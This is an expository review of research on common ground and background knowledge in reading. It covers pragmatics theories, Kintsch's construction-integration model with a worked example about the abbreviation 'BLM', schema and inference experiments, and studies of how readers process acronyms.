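# Common ground and background knowledge in reading: how readers interpret abbreviations, social references and rhetorical questions

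## What a text leaves for its reader to supply

A written sentence states only part of what its writer communicates. Readers use what they already know to work out the rest, such as whom a name refers to, what an abbreviation stands for, which dispute a remark is part of, and whether a question is rhetorical. Much of this depends on common ground, the information that writer and reader both take for granted and assume the other does too. Philosophers, linguists and psychologists have studied common ground for half a century, and computer scientists now ask how far language models can make the same inferences as readers.

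Allein, Truşcă and Moens (2023), in *Interpretation modeling*, asked readers to rewrite sentences from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Readers saw only the sentence and the title of the post, and were asked to use their own words and include any hidden messages. Three examples show some of what readers add. One writer complained that a lot of people post about "BLM" on Instagram and Facebook, and wondered whether they would act when faced with racism. A reader wrote that people might support Black Lives Matter and post about it, but are not true activists if they would do nothing when they encountered racism. Another writer held that if a woman physically cannot give birth, a judge should verify this, which a reader rewrote as "Women should not have autonomy over their own bodies." A third writer asked, "Do people even know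 why Lenin abandoned Socialism?" and a reader wrote, "Many people don't know why Lenin abandoned Socialism."

### Common ground

Two people can know the same thing without it being common ground between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) illustrates this with Betty, who emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow and then sends Barney the same message. Each man knows her plans, but neither knows that the other does. If Betty had written to both in a single email, her visit would be common ground.

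The term "common ground" seems to go back to lectures that the philosopher Paul Grice gave in 1967, and Robert Stalnaker made it a technical notion in the 1970s. In *Common Ground*, Stalnaker (2002) begins with common belief. A group has a common belief when everyone in it believes something, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. Stalnaker then weakens the first condition, because people often grant a point for argument's sake. Everyone need only accept the claim for the purpose of the conversation, provided that everyone believes that everyone accepts it, and so on.

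Nobody can inspect common ground directly, so each party has only a belief about what it contains, and these beliefs can differ. In *Common ground*, a chapter of *Using Language*, the psychologist Herbert Clark (1996) imagines a father and son on a beach. The father believes they both take the shell in his hand for a snail shell, while the son believes they both take it for a conch. They discover the mistake only later, when the father mentions "the snail shell" and the son asks which snail shell he means.

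The words "and so on without end" create a bigger problem than they seem to, as Clark and Marshall's *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (1981) shows with a story about a cinema. Ann wants to ask Bob whether he has ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy that night, by which she means *Monkey Business*. That morning, they both read in the early edition of the newspaper that the Roxy is showing *A Day at the Races*. If only Ann sees the correction in the late edition, Bob will think of the wrong film, so Ann needs to know that Bob knows which film is showing. In the next version, Bob also sees the correction and circles it, and Ann finds his circle without Bob learning of it. She knows that he knows, but he thinks she still has the old film in mind, so he is likely to pick the wrong one again. Ann must therefore also know that Bob knows that she knows. Clark and Marshall give two further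 versions. In each, the condition that fixed the previous version is met but is not enough, and more versions can be built the same way without end.

If Ann had to check every layer, she would never finish a noun phrase, yet people produce noun phrases in seconds. Clark and Marshall doubt that people normally manage this by checking only the first three or four layers. They cite an experiment with cartoons of people thinking about people thinking, in which no more than half of the twelve-year-olds coped with the second layer and fewer than a third with the third. Much younger children, however, already refer to things successfully much of the time. Clark and Marshall concede that this evidence isn't conclusive, but add that even adults easily lose track of anything beyond the fourth layer.

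Their own answer is that people look for a single piece of evidence from which all the layers follow. They adapt a definition by the philosopher David Lewis. Two people mutually know that *p* if some state of affairs *G* meets these conditions:

1. Both have reason to believe that *G* holds.
2. *G* indicates to both that each of them has reason to believe that *G* holds.
3. *G* indicates to both that *p*.

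For example, Ann and Bob are sitting at a table with a candle between them. Each sees the candle and sees the other looking at it. Neither has to work through the layers of knowledge that follow (Ann knows that Bob knows that Ann sees the candle, and so on), because either could derive as many as needed.

Shared surroundings provide such evidence in the candle example. A shared conversation can provide it too. Once Ann has said that she bought a candle, she can speak of "the candle", and even of "the wick", since everyone knows that candles have wicks. Belonging to the same community can also provide evidence. If Ann and Bob have established that they are both psychiatrists, each can assume that the other knows whatever every psychiatrist knows. All this evidence depends on assumptions that may be wrong. Bob may not have been looking at the candle, he may have misheard Ann or forgotten what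 she told him, or he may never have learned something that Ann supposes all psychiatrists know.

Philosophers still argue over how serious the regress is. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson object that speakers would need an infinite series of checks to tell mutual knowledge from knowledge they merely share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects that objection because a short formula can represent infinitely many layers and nobody needs to verify them one by one. On its account, the real difficulty is that if common ground consists of beliefs, people would have to hold infinitely many. Kent Bach and Robert Harnish avoid this by stopping at the third layer. Lewis avoided it by appealing to reasons to believe rather than beliefs, since a person can have infinitely many reasons and form only the first few of the beliefs. Whichever account is right, there is still the practical question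 of what evidence a reader has of what the writer took for granted.

### From conversation to the page

In conversation, speakers keep getting evidence of whether they have been understood. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, reproduce a recorded exchange in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car, but stumbles over the last word. Barbara asks "have a car?", and answers no only after Alan says "yeah". In this process, which Clark and Brennan call grounding, one person presents an utterance and the other gives evidence of having understood it well enough for the purpose at hand. That evidence can be an "uh huh", a fitting reply or simply continued attention. If the listener looks puzzled, the speaker tries again.

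A writer gets no response from readers while writing. Clark and Brennan compare media by what they make possible. People who talk face to face are in the same place, see and hear each other, receive each utterance as it is produced, can respond at the same time, and take their turns in order. Correspondents by letter or email have none of these advantages, but the recipient can reread the message and the sender can revise it before sending it. The recipient has to work harder to understand, because he or she has to imagine a suitable context for both the sender and the message. Clark and Brennan leave books and newspapers out of the comparison, but the author of a book is at a greater disadvantage than the writer of a letter, who can at least expect a reply. Someone who posts on a forum is somewhere in between, because any reader may ask what the post meant, though the question may come hours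 later and most readers will not ask.

Writers and readers can rarely rely on shared surroundings. Signs are an exception, since "Break glass to sound alarm" makes sense on a fire alarm but not, as Clark and Marshall remark, on the back of a professor's coat. In place of earlier conversation, writer and reader share what the text has said so far. Clark and Marshall suggest that Jane Austen could write *Pride and Prejudice* as though she were speaking it to each reader, and so could count on what she had already told them. A reader who sees only one sentence from a forum post has no earlier sentences to count on. Writer and reader are also usually strangers, who by Clark's definition have no personal common ground, so they can't draw on memories of things done together. They have to rely mostly on what they share as members of a community.

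Clark defines a community by its shared expertise. New Zealanders, eye surgeons and baseball fans each have facts, habits and skills that they expect fellow members to know, and each group has its own vocabulary. Clark's examples include "rbi", which a speaker can use only after establishing that both parties are baseball fans, and "fruit", which to a botanist means the ripened ovary of a plant, edible or not. A writer who uses such a word without explanation assumes that the reader belongs to the right community.

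People can judge fairly accurately what others in their own group know. Clark reports experiments by Susan Fussell and Robert Krauss, who showed Columbia University students pictures of fifteen public figures and asked how recognisable each would be to other Columbia students. The ratings correlated at .95 with the share of students who could name the person, which was 93 percent for Woody Allen and 7 percent for the financier Carl Icahn. But the students' own knowledge influenced their ratings. About half could name General Alexander Haig, and they thought him much more recognisable than the other half did. A writer who is very used to an abbreviation can likewise overestimate how many readers know it. Forum writers also have a harder task than the students, who were judging people much like themselves.

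In conversation, people quickly discover when they have guessed wrong about someone's community. Ellen Isaacs and Clark had one person tell another how to arrange sixteen postcards of New York landmarks. Nobody told the 32 pairs who was a New Yorker, but after two postcards they could tell 85 percent of the time, from clues such as whether a partner recognised the name of a building. A writer, by contrast, has to make one guess about the whole audience before anyone reads the text.

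### Saying, implying and taking for granted

Readers supply more than one kind of information. *Children's developing conversational and reading inference skills* (Wilson, Cain and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks "How was the theatre trip?" and gets the answer "There was a train strike." The answer literally reports only the strike, but it also conveys that the speaker never got to the theatre. This is an implicature, something a person communicates without saying it. According to Grice, listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating and is therefore informative, relevant and truthful. The strike is relevant to the question only if it stopped the speaker from getting to the theatre, so the listener concludes that it did.

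Implicatures change with the situation even when the words stay the same. Someone who says "I packed a book" when asked what is in their bag implies that the bag contains nothing else. If they say it in reply to an offer of bookmarks for anyone who packed a book, they don't imply this.

A presupposition is something a speaker or writer takes for granted in using a sentence. Anyone who says "I went to Paris again" reports one visit and takes an earlier one for granted. The audience need not have known about the earlier visit. In Stalnaker's example, Alice tells Bob that she cannot come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob did not know that Alice had a sister, but he does not protest or ask for proof, and from then on they both take the sister for granted. Lewis named this process "accommodation" in 1979. Stalnaker quotes his rule that when a remark requires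 a presupposition that is not yet in place, the presupposition comes into existence at that point, other things being equal and within certain limits.

Stalnaker thinks ordinary reasoning is enough to explain why Bob believes Alice has a sister. Bob notices that Alice speaks as if he already knew about her sister, and he assumes she knows whether she has one. This reasoning reaches its limits when what the speaker takes for granted deserves a comment of its own. In an example Stalnaker borrows from Kai von Fintel, a daughter tells her father she forgot to mention that she and her fiancé are moving to Seattle next week.

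Gerald Gazdar complained that if hearers can supply a missing presupposition whenever one is needed, no example could count against the theory that presuppositions are shared assumptions. Stalnaker replies that he wanted to describe what speakers tend to treat as common ground when they use certain expressions, and then to explain, case by case, why they do. He was not trying to define which sentences have presuppositions.

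Readers have less chance to object than Bob had. Anyone who answers the question about Lenin, or agrees with its point, goes along with the claim that Lenin abandoned socialism. The reader who turned the question into a statement also left that claim intact. Bob had good reason to believe Alice because she is an authority on her own family, but a stranger on a forum has no such authority on Soviet history. A reader may well let the claim pass just to follow the sentence. This is acceptance in Stalnaker's sense, which does not require belief.

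Readers bring background knowledge to a text, and much of it is not common ground. Background knowledge is whatever the reader knew beforehand, whether or not the writer shares it or relied on it. Clark mentions Sherlock Holmes, who can tell from the calluses on a man's thumb that he is a shoemaker. Both men know the shoemaker's trade, but it is not common ground between them unless the shoemaker realises what Holmes has seen. Similarly, a historian who reads the question about Lenin knows a great deal about him that the writer never counted on. That knowledge still enters into the historian's situation model, the mental representation of what the text is about.

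The difference matters when readers report what a writer meant. The reader who expanded "BLM" had to know the movement's name and suppose that the writer expected readers to know it. That supposition is fairly safe, because people who write bare initials must expect their readers to recognise them. The remark about the judge gives less evidence of what its writer expected readers to know. Its reader seems to have known of the public dispute over women's control of their bodies and assumed the writer was addressing it. The writer may have been, but the words "once again" in the original sentence refer to something earlier in the post that the reader never saw, and the writer may have been relying on that instead.

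## How background knowledge enters the understanding of a text

The reader who interpreted "BLM" as Black Lives Matter needed to know more than the movement's name, because the same letters stand for the Bureau of Land Management, the agency that manages much of the federal land in the American West. Many Americans know both, yet few would think of the agency while reading a complaint about Instagram posts and racism. In *The role of knowledge in discourse comprehension*, the psychologist Walter Kintsch (1988) proposed the construction-integration model to explain how readers arrive at the right meaning. Much later work on text comprehension either builds on the model or challenges it.

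### Construction and integration

In *Sentence Memory*, Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues (1990) use "dumb" rules, which build possible meanings without first checking them against the context. Given a sentence about money lost when a masked gunman robbed a bank, a dumb rule builds one interpretation in which he robbed a financial institution and another in which he robbed the side of a river. A later step removes the river interpretation. "Smart" rules would use the context to pick the right meaning straight away, but Kintsch and colleagues think such rules are very hard to get right because contexts keep changing.

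During construction, the reader breaks the wording into propositions, small units of meaning that join a predicate to the things it applies to, such as "going" to "Nick" and "the movies". Each proposition then brings to mind whatever the reader associates with it, whether or not it suits the context. The reader sometimes has to make an inference to connect the propositions, and Kintsch and Rawson include working out whom a pronoun refers to among these inferences. The propositions, associations and inferences form a network. Two items in it have a positive link if they come from the same phrase or belong together in the reader's experience, and a negative link if they exclude each other.

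During integration, activation spreads through this network. Activation is a number for how strongly an item figures in the reader's understanding. If *x*ⱼ is the current activation of item *j*, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between items *i* and *j*, each item first receives the weighted sum of all the activations:

*x*′ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ

The model multiplies the activation vector by the matrix of connections, sets any negative result to zero, and divides every value by the total so that the activations again add up to 1. It repeats this cycle until the values stop changing.

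The complaint about "BLM" gives a small example with four items: Instagram, racism, Black Lives Matter and the Bureau of Land Management. The weights below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in a reader. Racism has a strong link to Black Lives Matter and none to the Bureau. Instagram has a moderate link to the movement and a faint one to the Bureau, since government agencies post there too. The two meanings of "BLM" exclude each other, so the link between them is negative.

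| | Instagram | racism | Black Lives Matter | Bureau of Land Management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| racism | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Black Lives Matter | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Bureau of Land Management | 0.1 | 0 | −0.6 | 1 |

Every item starts at 0.25. In the first cycle, Black Lives Matter receives 0.25 × (0.4 + 0.8 + 1 − 0.6) = 0.4, and the Bureau receives 0.25 × (0.1 + 0 − 0.6 + 1) = 0.125. Instagram receives 0.5 and racism 0.575, for a total of 1.6. Dividing by that total leaves Black Lives Matter at 0.25 and the Bureau at 0.08. In the second cycle, the Bureau's sum is −0.04, so it drops to zero and stays there.

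| | Instagram | racism | Black Lives Matter | Bureau of Land Management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After cycle 1 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| After cycle 2 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0 |
| After cycle 3 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Settled | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0 |

With these weights, "Instagram" would have been enough to eliminate the Bureau. Without "racism" in the sentence, the Bureau lasts only one cycle longer. If a reader has never heard of Black Lives Matter, that item is missing from the network, so nothing suppresses the Bureau, and it settles at 0.09. The Bureau barely fits the rest of the sentence, but it is the only meaning this reader has for the abbreviation, and integration can only select among the meanings that construction has produced.

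There is some evidence that readers consider meanings the context rules out. Robert Till, Ernest Mross and Kintsch had people read a sentence about townspeople who found every building collapsed except the mint, then decide whether a string of letters was a word. About a fifth of a second after "mint", participants were quicker to recognise words related to either of its meanings, money or sweets. By half a second, only the words related to money still had an advantage. The advantage for "earthquake", which the sentence suggests but does not mention, took up to a second to appear. The model predicts this order, with indiscriminate association first, selection next and the wider inference last.

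The model is weaker as an account of where the network comes from. A person's general knowledge is far too large to write down, so the researcher decides which associations to include and how strong to make them, usually knowing which interpretation the network should reach. In a story about a crash in the price of herbs, "mint" would need a third meaning that the original simulation did not include. The result can also depend heavily on the chosen weights. In one of Kintsch's examples, a lawyer discusses a case with a judge, followed by "He said" and a promise to send the defendant to prison. With the published weights, the network settles on the judge as the speaker. If the researcher lowers the two 0.7 links to 0.45 and two of the four 0.9 links to 0.6, the network never settles, and the judge and the lawyer gain and lose activation together as possible speakers. The BLM example has the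 same limitation. It shows how context could select an expansion, but it is not evidence that readers select one this way.

### Remembering the words and remembering the situation

Kintsch and colleagues divide what remains after integration into the exact wording, the propositions the text expresses (the textbase) and the situation model. A reader who doesn't know what "BLM" means can still report that a lot of people post about BLM on Instagram. That reader has an adequate textbase, but their situation model is missing what the posts are about.

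Susan Zimny, one of their co-authors, measured how long each kind of memory lasts. She wrote 18 short texts about familiar routines, such as going to the movies, and then asked people which of several sentences they had seen. Some sentences came straight from the text, some were close paraphrases, some stated things readers could infer, and some were new but suited the setting. If people accept original sentences more readily than paraphrases, they must remember the wording. If they accept paraphrases more readily than inferences, they remember what the text expressed, and if they accept inferences more readily than new sentences, they remember the situation. Memory for the wording appeared only on the immediate test. Memory for what the text expressed faded over four days but did not vanish, and memory for the situation stayed high throughout.

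The model reproduced the ordering. For a two-sentence text in which Nick decides to go to the movies and looks at the newspaper, the simulation gave an original sentence a familiarity of 347, a paraphrase 300, the inference "Nick wanted to see a film" 256 and the unrelated "Nick went swimming" 153. Kintsch and colleagues found the weights by trial and error, so the fit is less impressive than it looks. They also warn that how quickly people forget depends on the material and the task, and that people in other experiments remember wording for a long time.

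In an older and more famous experiment, reported in *Sentence memory*, Bransford, Barclay and Franks (1972) gave people sentences about turtles resting on a log while a fish swam beneath them. Afterwards people readily accepted as the original a version in which the fish swam beneath the log, which describes the same scene in different words. They were less likely to accept this change when the turtles had been beside the log, because it then altered the scene. Rachev (2025) did not find this difference in a Bulgarian replication. One unsuccessful replication does not refute the distinction between wording and situation, which Zimny's results also support, but the turtle experiment is no longer sufficient evidence for it on its own.

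### What happens when knowledge differs

If readers use what they already know to work out the situation a text describes, they should understand very little without the relevant knowledge. John Bransford and Marcia Johnson tested this in *Contextual Prerequisites for Understanding* (1972) with a passage about washing clothes. It contains no difficult words but makes almost no sense to readers who don't know the topic. The passage begins, "The procedure is actually quite simple. First you arrange things into different groups" (quoted in *Bransford and Johnson (1972)* on the teaching site Psychology Rocks).

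Bransford and Johnson had people listen to a passage about doing laundry. They told 18 people the topic beforehand, told 17 afterwards and never told another 17. Those told beforehand recalled an average of 5.83 of the 18 ideas, compared with 2.65 for those told afterwards and 2.82 for those never told. All of them knew how to do laundry, but the last two groups lacked the cue to use that knowledge as they listened. Learning the topic afterwards did not help, apparently because people had by then kept too little of the passage to reinterpret.

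*Frameworks for Comprehending Discourse* (Anderson, Reynolds and colleagues, 1976; published as a journal article the following year) reports an experiment that gave readers no topic. Each of its two passages can be read in two ways. One begins "Rocky slowly got up from the mat, planning his escape", and most people take it to be about a prisoner, although every sentence also suits a wrestler. The other describes four friends who meet on Saturday night to play either cards or woodwind instruments, depending on the interpretation. Thirty students training to teach music and thirty from weight-lifting classes read both passages, then answered multiple-choice questions that each had two correct answers, one for each interpretation.

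The weight-lifters gave the wrestling answer to 64 percent of the questions about the Rocky passage, compared with 28 percent for the music students. On the Saturday evening passage, the music students gave the musical answer 71 percent of the time and the weight-lifters 29 percent. Neither group remembered more of the text overall, so they differed in how they interpreted the passages, not in how carefully they read. Averaged over the two passages, 62 percent of readers said another interpretation had never occurred to them. Another 20 percent noticed one only during the test or while filling in the final questionnaire.

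All the music students were women and all the weight-lifters were men, so the groups differed in sex as well as specialism. A later study by Sjogren and Timpson found that sex and college major were both related to interpretation. Reynolds, Taylor and colleagues (1981) report in *Cultural Schemata and Reading Comprehension* that replications mostly produced the same pattern, but that more readers noticed the alternative interpretation while reading. The finding that background influences interpretation has therefore held up better than the claim that readers do not notice other interpretations.

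Anderson and colleagues explained their results by schemata, which are general knowledge structures with slots to fill, such as one for a wrestling match. They thought that a dominant schema can lead people to impose one interpretation without even subconsciously considering another. This is hard to reconcile with the results for "mint", where the unsuitable meaning was briefly active. But people could hardly report an association that lasted less than half a second, so they may truthfully deny having noticed an alternative. Kintsch (2005), in *An Overview of Top-Down and Bottom-Up Effects in Comprehension*, accepts that schemata have powerful effects but denies that they work as filters. He writes that reading activates knowledge "promiscuously". If a schema such as grocery shopping has links to much of the text, it becomes highly active and supports whatever fits it. But a shopper's bad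 temper, which is not part of the schema, also stays in the reader's memory of the story.

Differences in culture affect reading much as differences in specialism do. Steffensen, Jogdeo and Anderson (1978), in *A cross-cultural perspective on reading comprehension*, gave 20 Americans and 19 Indians two letters, one about an American wedding and one about an Indian wedding. The Americans recalled an average of 52.4 ideas from the American letter and 37.9 from the Indian one, while the Indians recalled 37.6 from the Indian letter and 27.3 from the American one. Each group recalled more from the letter about its own culture, so one letter being harder can't explain both results. Readers also read the letter from their own culture faster, and they distorted the other. For example, the American bride wore her grandmother's wedding dress as a mark of tradition, but an Indian reader recalled that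 the dress was too old and out of fashion. That reader understood the words and drew a sensible conclusion, but from the wrong background knowledge.

Readers who live in the same country can also differ in this way, though less sharply. Reynolds and colleagues gave 186 American eighth-graders a letter about an exchange of insults in a school lunch queue. The letter mentioned "the dozens", a game of ritual insults known mainly among Black Americans. Black pupils more often described the scene as verbal play, while white pupils more often described it as a fight. But many Black pupils also took it for a fight, and the groups differed only slightly when they rated possible inferences. Belonging to the community made the intended reading more likely, but it did not reliably predict how an individual pupil would interpret the letter.

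### Knowledge against reading skill

Good readers tend to know more, so it is hard to tell whether their reading skill or their knowledge helps them understand a text. Donna Recht and Lauren Leslie separated the two in *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text* (1988). They chose 64 seventh and eighth graders so that half of the good readers and half of the poor readers knew a lot about baseball, while the rest knew little. The pupils read a 625-word account of half an inning, then acted it out with wooden figures on a model field, retold it and summarised it. Pupils who knew a lot about baseball did much better on all three tasks. Reading ability made no significant difference, and poor readers who knew the game well outperformed good readers who knew little about it.

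Wolfgang Schneider, Joachim Körkel and Franz Weinert found a similar pattern in 1989 with German children and football, measuring general aptitude instead of reading skill. Reading skill may still matter, because Recht and Leslie had only 16 pupils in each group, too few to rule out a moderate effect. They also chose a topic on which some children are experts, and all their pupils could read the text well enough to take part. In *Effects of Vocabulary Difficulty, Text Cohesion and Schema Availability on Reading Comprehension*, an Illinois report from the same period, topic familiarity and vocabulary difficulty each affected comprehension, but familiarity did not make difficult words less of a hindrance. Reid Smith, Pamela Snow and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of primary-school children in *The Role of Background Knowledge in Reading Comprehension* (2021) and concluded that knowledge generally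 helps and can partly make up for weak reading skills.

Additional knowledge may help readers more once they already know a certain amount about a topic. Tenaha O'Reilly, Zuowei Wang and John Sabatini tested 3,534 high-school students on their knowledge of ecology and then on their reading comprehension in the same topic (*How Much Knowledge Is Too Little?*, 2019). Among students who scored below about 59 percent on the knowledge test, those who knew more understood only slightly more (standardised slope 0.18). Above that score, the relationship was much stronger (0.81). Knowing certain words, such as "ecosystem" and "habitat", was an especially good predictor of which side of the threshold a student fell on.

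The construction-integration model offers one possible explanation of why there might be a threshold, though the study did not test it. A few isolated facts have little to connect with, so they gain little activation from the text or from each other, whereas in a dense network each new fact supports many others. The 59 percent figure comes from one test on one topic, so there is no reason to expect the same number to apply to forum posts about policing. O'Reilly and colleagues also did not teach the students any ecology, so students above the threshold may have differed from the others in ways besides their knowledge of the subject.

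### How much readers infer without being asked

None of these experiments shows when readers make their inferences, because people may work out an answer only when they are asked the question. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a family who arrive somewhere, fling open the car doors, hear gulls and feel salt spray. Readers need to infer that the family is at the seaside for the sentences to make sense together. They may also imagine a sandy beach, but the text is coherent without one. Psychologists call the sandy beach an elaborative inference, and since the early 1990s they have disagreed about how far readers normally go beyond the necessary inferences.

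In *Inference During Reading* (1992), Gail McKoon and Roger Ratcliff took the minimalist position that readers automatically make only two sorts of inference: those that connect neighbouring parts of the text, and those that rest on information the reader can retrieve quickly and easily. Readers make more elaborate inferences only when they have a special goal, such as preparing for an exam. Part of the evidence was that readers often fail to make inferences that seem obvious. Barbara Dosher and Albert Corbett had tested sentences that imply a familiar instrument, as stirring implies a spoon, and found signs that people thought of the instrument only when instructed to guess it. McKoon and Ratcliff had earlier used a sentence about an actress who suddenly falls from the fourteenth storey. Most people asked what happened next would say that she died, but the memory tests suggested that readers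 had stored something much vaguer, closer to "something bad happened".

Arthur Graesser, Murray Singer and Tom Trabasso replied with a constructionist theory in *Constructing Inferences During Narrative Text Comprehension* (1994). They argued that readers search for meaning, and above all want to know why things happen and why the writer mentions them. The theory therefore predicts that readers infer causes and characters' goals as they read, even when the relevant information is far back in the story. It does not predict that they routinely infer instruments or future events, because these don't explain anything the text has said so far, so the examples of the spoon and the dead actress are not evidence against it.

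Singer and colleagues used pairs of sentences to test whether readers infer causes. In one pair, Dorothy pours a bucket of water on a bonfire and the fire goes out. In another, she only puts the bucket down beside the fire before it goes out. People who read the first pair were faster to confirm that water extinguishes fire, a fact neither pair states. Apparently they had already used it to connect the two sentences. A minimalist can accept this result, since the sentences are next to each other. Soyoung Suh and Trabasso studied connections between sentences further apart. In one of their stories, Betty wants to give her mother a present but can't find anything she can afford, and later she decides to knit a sweater. Readers thought of the present again when she began to knit. They did so less when Betty had already bought a present and no longer needed the sweater for that purpose.

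Jason Albrecht and Edward O'Brien (1993) found that people slow down when a character described earlier as a strict vegetarian orders a cheeseburger, even if the sentences just before the order make sense with it. O'Brien and colleagues later added a statement that the character was no longer a vegetarian, and people still slowed down, though less. The word "cheeseburger" seems to have brought the old information back from memory, whether or not it still applied. The first result could also be explained by readers checking each event against the whole story, but readers doing that should have had no trouble with an ex-vegetarian eating a burger.

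This result has considerably changed the debate, which had always been partly about what counts as ordinary reading. McKoon and Ratcliff asked what happens automatically when readers have no particular goal, whereas Graesser and colleagues thought that people who read a story almost always have one. Most researchers now combine a passive process, in which the text reminds readers of related information whether or not it is relevant, with checks and explanations that depend on how much coherence the reader wants. Richter and Singer (2017) add validation to Kintsch's two phases. In this stage, readers compare what they have integrated with what they already know or believe. Richter and Singer also report that readers often fail to revise their understanding when they should.

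Nearly all this evidence comes from short stories written for experiments. An argument on a forum has no characters pursuing goals in the same sense, though its readers may still ask why the writer is making the point. On either theory, the instructions readers are given affect what they infer. Allein and colleagues asked people to include hidden messages in their rewriting, which is the kind of special goal that encourages elaborate inferences. The reader who saw a claim about women's autonomy in the remark about the judge might not have inferred this while scrolling past it.

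### Having the knowledge and using it

People who know more about a topic usually differ from others in many other ways, so researchers have also tried teaching everyone the same new facts. In the 1990s, Marcia Barnes and colleagues devised a method that uses an imaginary planet called Gan. Children learn facts about Gan and then hear a story in which every inference depends on one of those facts. If children failed to make inferences only because they lacked knowledge, they should now all make them equally well.

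Children who know the same facts don't always make the same inferences from a text. Barnes and colleagues found that older children still made more inferences than younger ones, and Kate Cain and colleagues found that children with good comprehension made more than children of the same age with poor comprehension. In *The Role of Knowledge Availability in Forming Inferences with Rural Middle Grade English Learners*, Barth, Daniel and colleagues followed 145 American pupils in the fifth and sixth grades for a month. About 60 percent were learning English as a second language, and all could read fluently at grade level. The pupils learned 14 facts about a made-up place called Gan, for example that its rivers and ponds contain orange juice, and practised until they could recall them all. They then listened to a story in seven episodes and answered questions that required them to combine the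 facts with what they heard.

Knowledge mattered a great deal. A month later, each fact that pupils remembered went with 0.83 more points on the inference questions, after allowing for their reading scores and language background. But English learners made fewer correct inferences than the other pupils at every stage, even after allowing for how many facts they recalled. The gaps ranged from about a third to just over half of a standard deviation. English learners also remembered slightly fewer facts, though not significantly so. A small difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 145, so the two groups' knowledge may not have been quite as equal as the design intended.

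Barth and colleagues suggest that the English learners may have had weaker links between the new facts and their other knowledge. In Kintsch's terms, the fact about orange juice would then be in memory, but a mention of a pond in the story would not activate it strongly enough for it to stay active. A direct question about what fills the ponds on Gan is a much better cue than a passing reference in a story. Similarly, a reader who could expand an abbreviation if asked may not recall the expansion when the abbreviation appears in a text.

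If readers understand less because they don't use what they already know, teaching them to use it should help even when they learn no new facts. In a study published in 2013, Carsten Elbro and Ida Buch-Iversen tested this with Norwegian sixth-graders. In eight half-hour lessons, the pupils practised filling in simple diagrams with one box for what the text said, another for what they had to add themselves and a third for the conclusion. Compared with classes that had their usual lessons, they became better at making inferences, and they also improved on a general test of reading comprehension.

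## Abbreviations: recognising and expanding them

Many people know what "DNA" refers to but could not say that it stands for deoxyribonucleic acid. Understanding an abbreviation is therefore different from expanding it, and psychologists have tested whether readers need to expand abbreviations to understand them. Computer scientists have mostly tested whether programs can produce the full phrase, which is easier to mark as right or wrong than understanding is.

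Strictly speaking, an acronym is an abbreviation that people pronounce as a word, such as NATO, while BBC is an initialism. Most psychologists who study abbreviations call both kinds acronyms.

### How people read familiar acronyms

Acronyms are useful to reading researchers because they can be very familiar and still break the rules of English spelling. In *Better the DVL You Know*, Laszlo and Federmeier (2007) recorded people's brain activity as they looked at acronyms, words, made-up words and meaningless strings of letters. They measured the N400, a voltage change linked to retrieving a word's meaning that occurs about 400 milliseconds after someone sees the word. The N400 gets smaller when the same word appears again. It also got smaller when participants saw a familiar acronym again, but not when they saw an unfamiliar one again.

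*Is There Room for the BBC in the Mental Lexicon?* (Brysbaert, Speybroeck and Vanderelst, 2009) pointed out a weakness in this evidence. Repetition reduced the N400 by 1.9 microvolts for acronyms and 1.2 for words, but also by 1.4 for made-up words, which have no stored meaning to retrieve. Older experiments had the same problem. People identify a letter more accurately in an acronym such as HDTV than in a random string (77 against 73 percent in one experiment). But they do better still with made-up words such as "dawk" (84 percent), and almost as well as with real words (88 percent). These tasks may only show that people process strings more easily when they look familiar or pronounceable.

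Brysbaert and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that depended on meaning. Twenty-four British students had to decide whether strings such as SANDWICH were English words. Just before each one, another string appeared for 48 milliseconds, followed by a row of hash signs for 36. This is usually too brief for people to identify the first string. Students recognised words in about 600 milliseconds after a related acronym, such as "BLT" before "sandwich", compared with 631 after an unrelated one. Related ordinary words, such as "fib" before "lie", had almost the same effect. The acronyms worked equally well whether they were written like BLT, blt or bLt, although earlier studies had found that people identify acronyms better in capitals.

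Students knew the acronyms in this experiment well. In an earlier survey, an average of 72 percent of students had given the same first association for each one. When Brysbaert and colleagues looked only at acronyms with unpronounceable spellings, the advantage was 25 milliseconds and just missed statistical significance. The experiment does not show whether readers expanded the acronyms into full phrases. Some of the words they had to recognise came from the full phrase, such as "television" after "TV" and "important" after "VIP", so silently expanding the acronym would have given readers the same advantage.

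Ganushchak, Krott and Meyer (2012), in *From gr8 to great*, used text-message shortcuts to test whether readers expand an abbreviation when they understand it. People associate the phrase "see you" with "goodbye", but the word "see" with "look". If readers turn "cu" into "see you", "cu" should help them recognise "look" as well as "goodbye". Students had a full second to read each shortcut or phrase. Both the shortcuts and the phrases made them quicker to recognise words like "goodbye". The phrases also made them 52 milliseconds quicker to recognise words like "look", but the shortcuts did not. The students had apparently understood the shortcuts without retrieving the words they stand for.

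There were only ten such shortcuts, and the students typically read and wrote them about once a week, so less familiar shortcuts may work differently. In a further analysis of shortcuts for single words, those that students used every day had a large effect even when they flashed up for 57 milliseconds, while those they rarely used had none. That comparison rests on very few responses, but *Does Net-Speak Experience Interfere With the Processing of Standard Words?* describes an experiment with a similar pattern, in which forms such as "txt" helped people more if they had more experience of online language. Ganushchak and colleagues concluded that readers can reach the meaning either directly or through the full form. When readers have never seen a shortcut before, they have to build its meaning from its parts.

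Eye movements provide separate evidence that readers don't silently expand familiar initialisms. Slattery, Pollatsek and Rayner compared "a FBI" with "an FBI" in *The time course of phonological and orthographic processing of acronyms in reading*. Readers' first look at the acronym was longer after "a", because the name of the letter F begins with a vowel sound. If they had expanded it to "Federal Bureau of Investigation", "a" would have been the right article.

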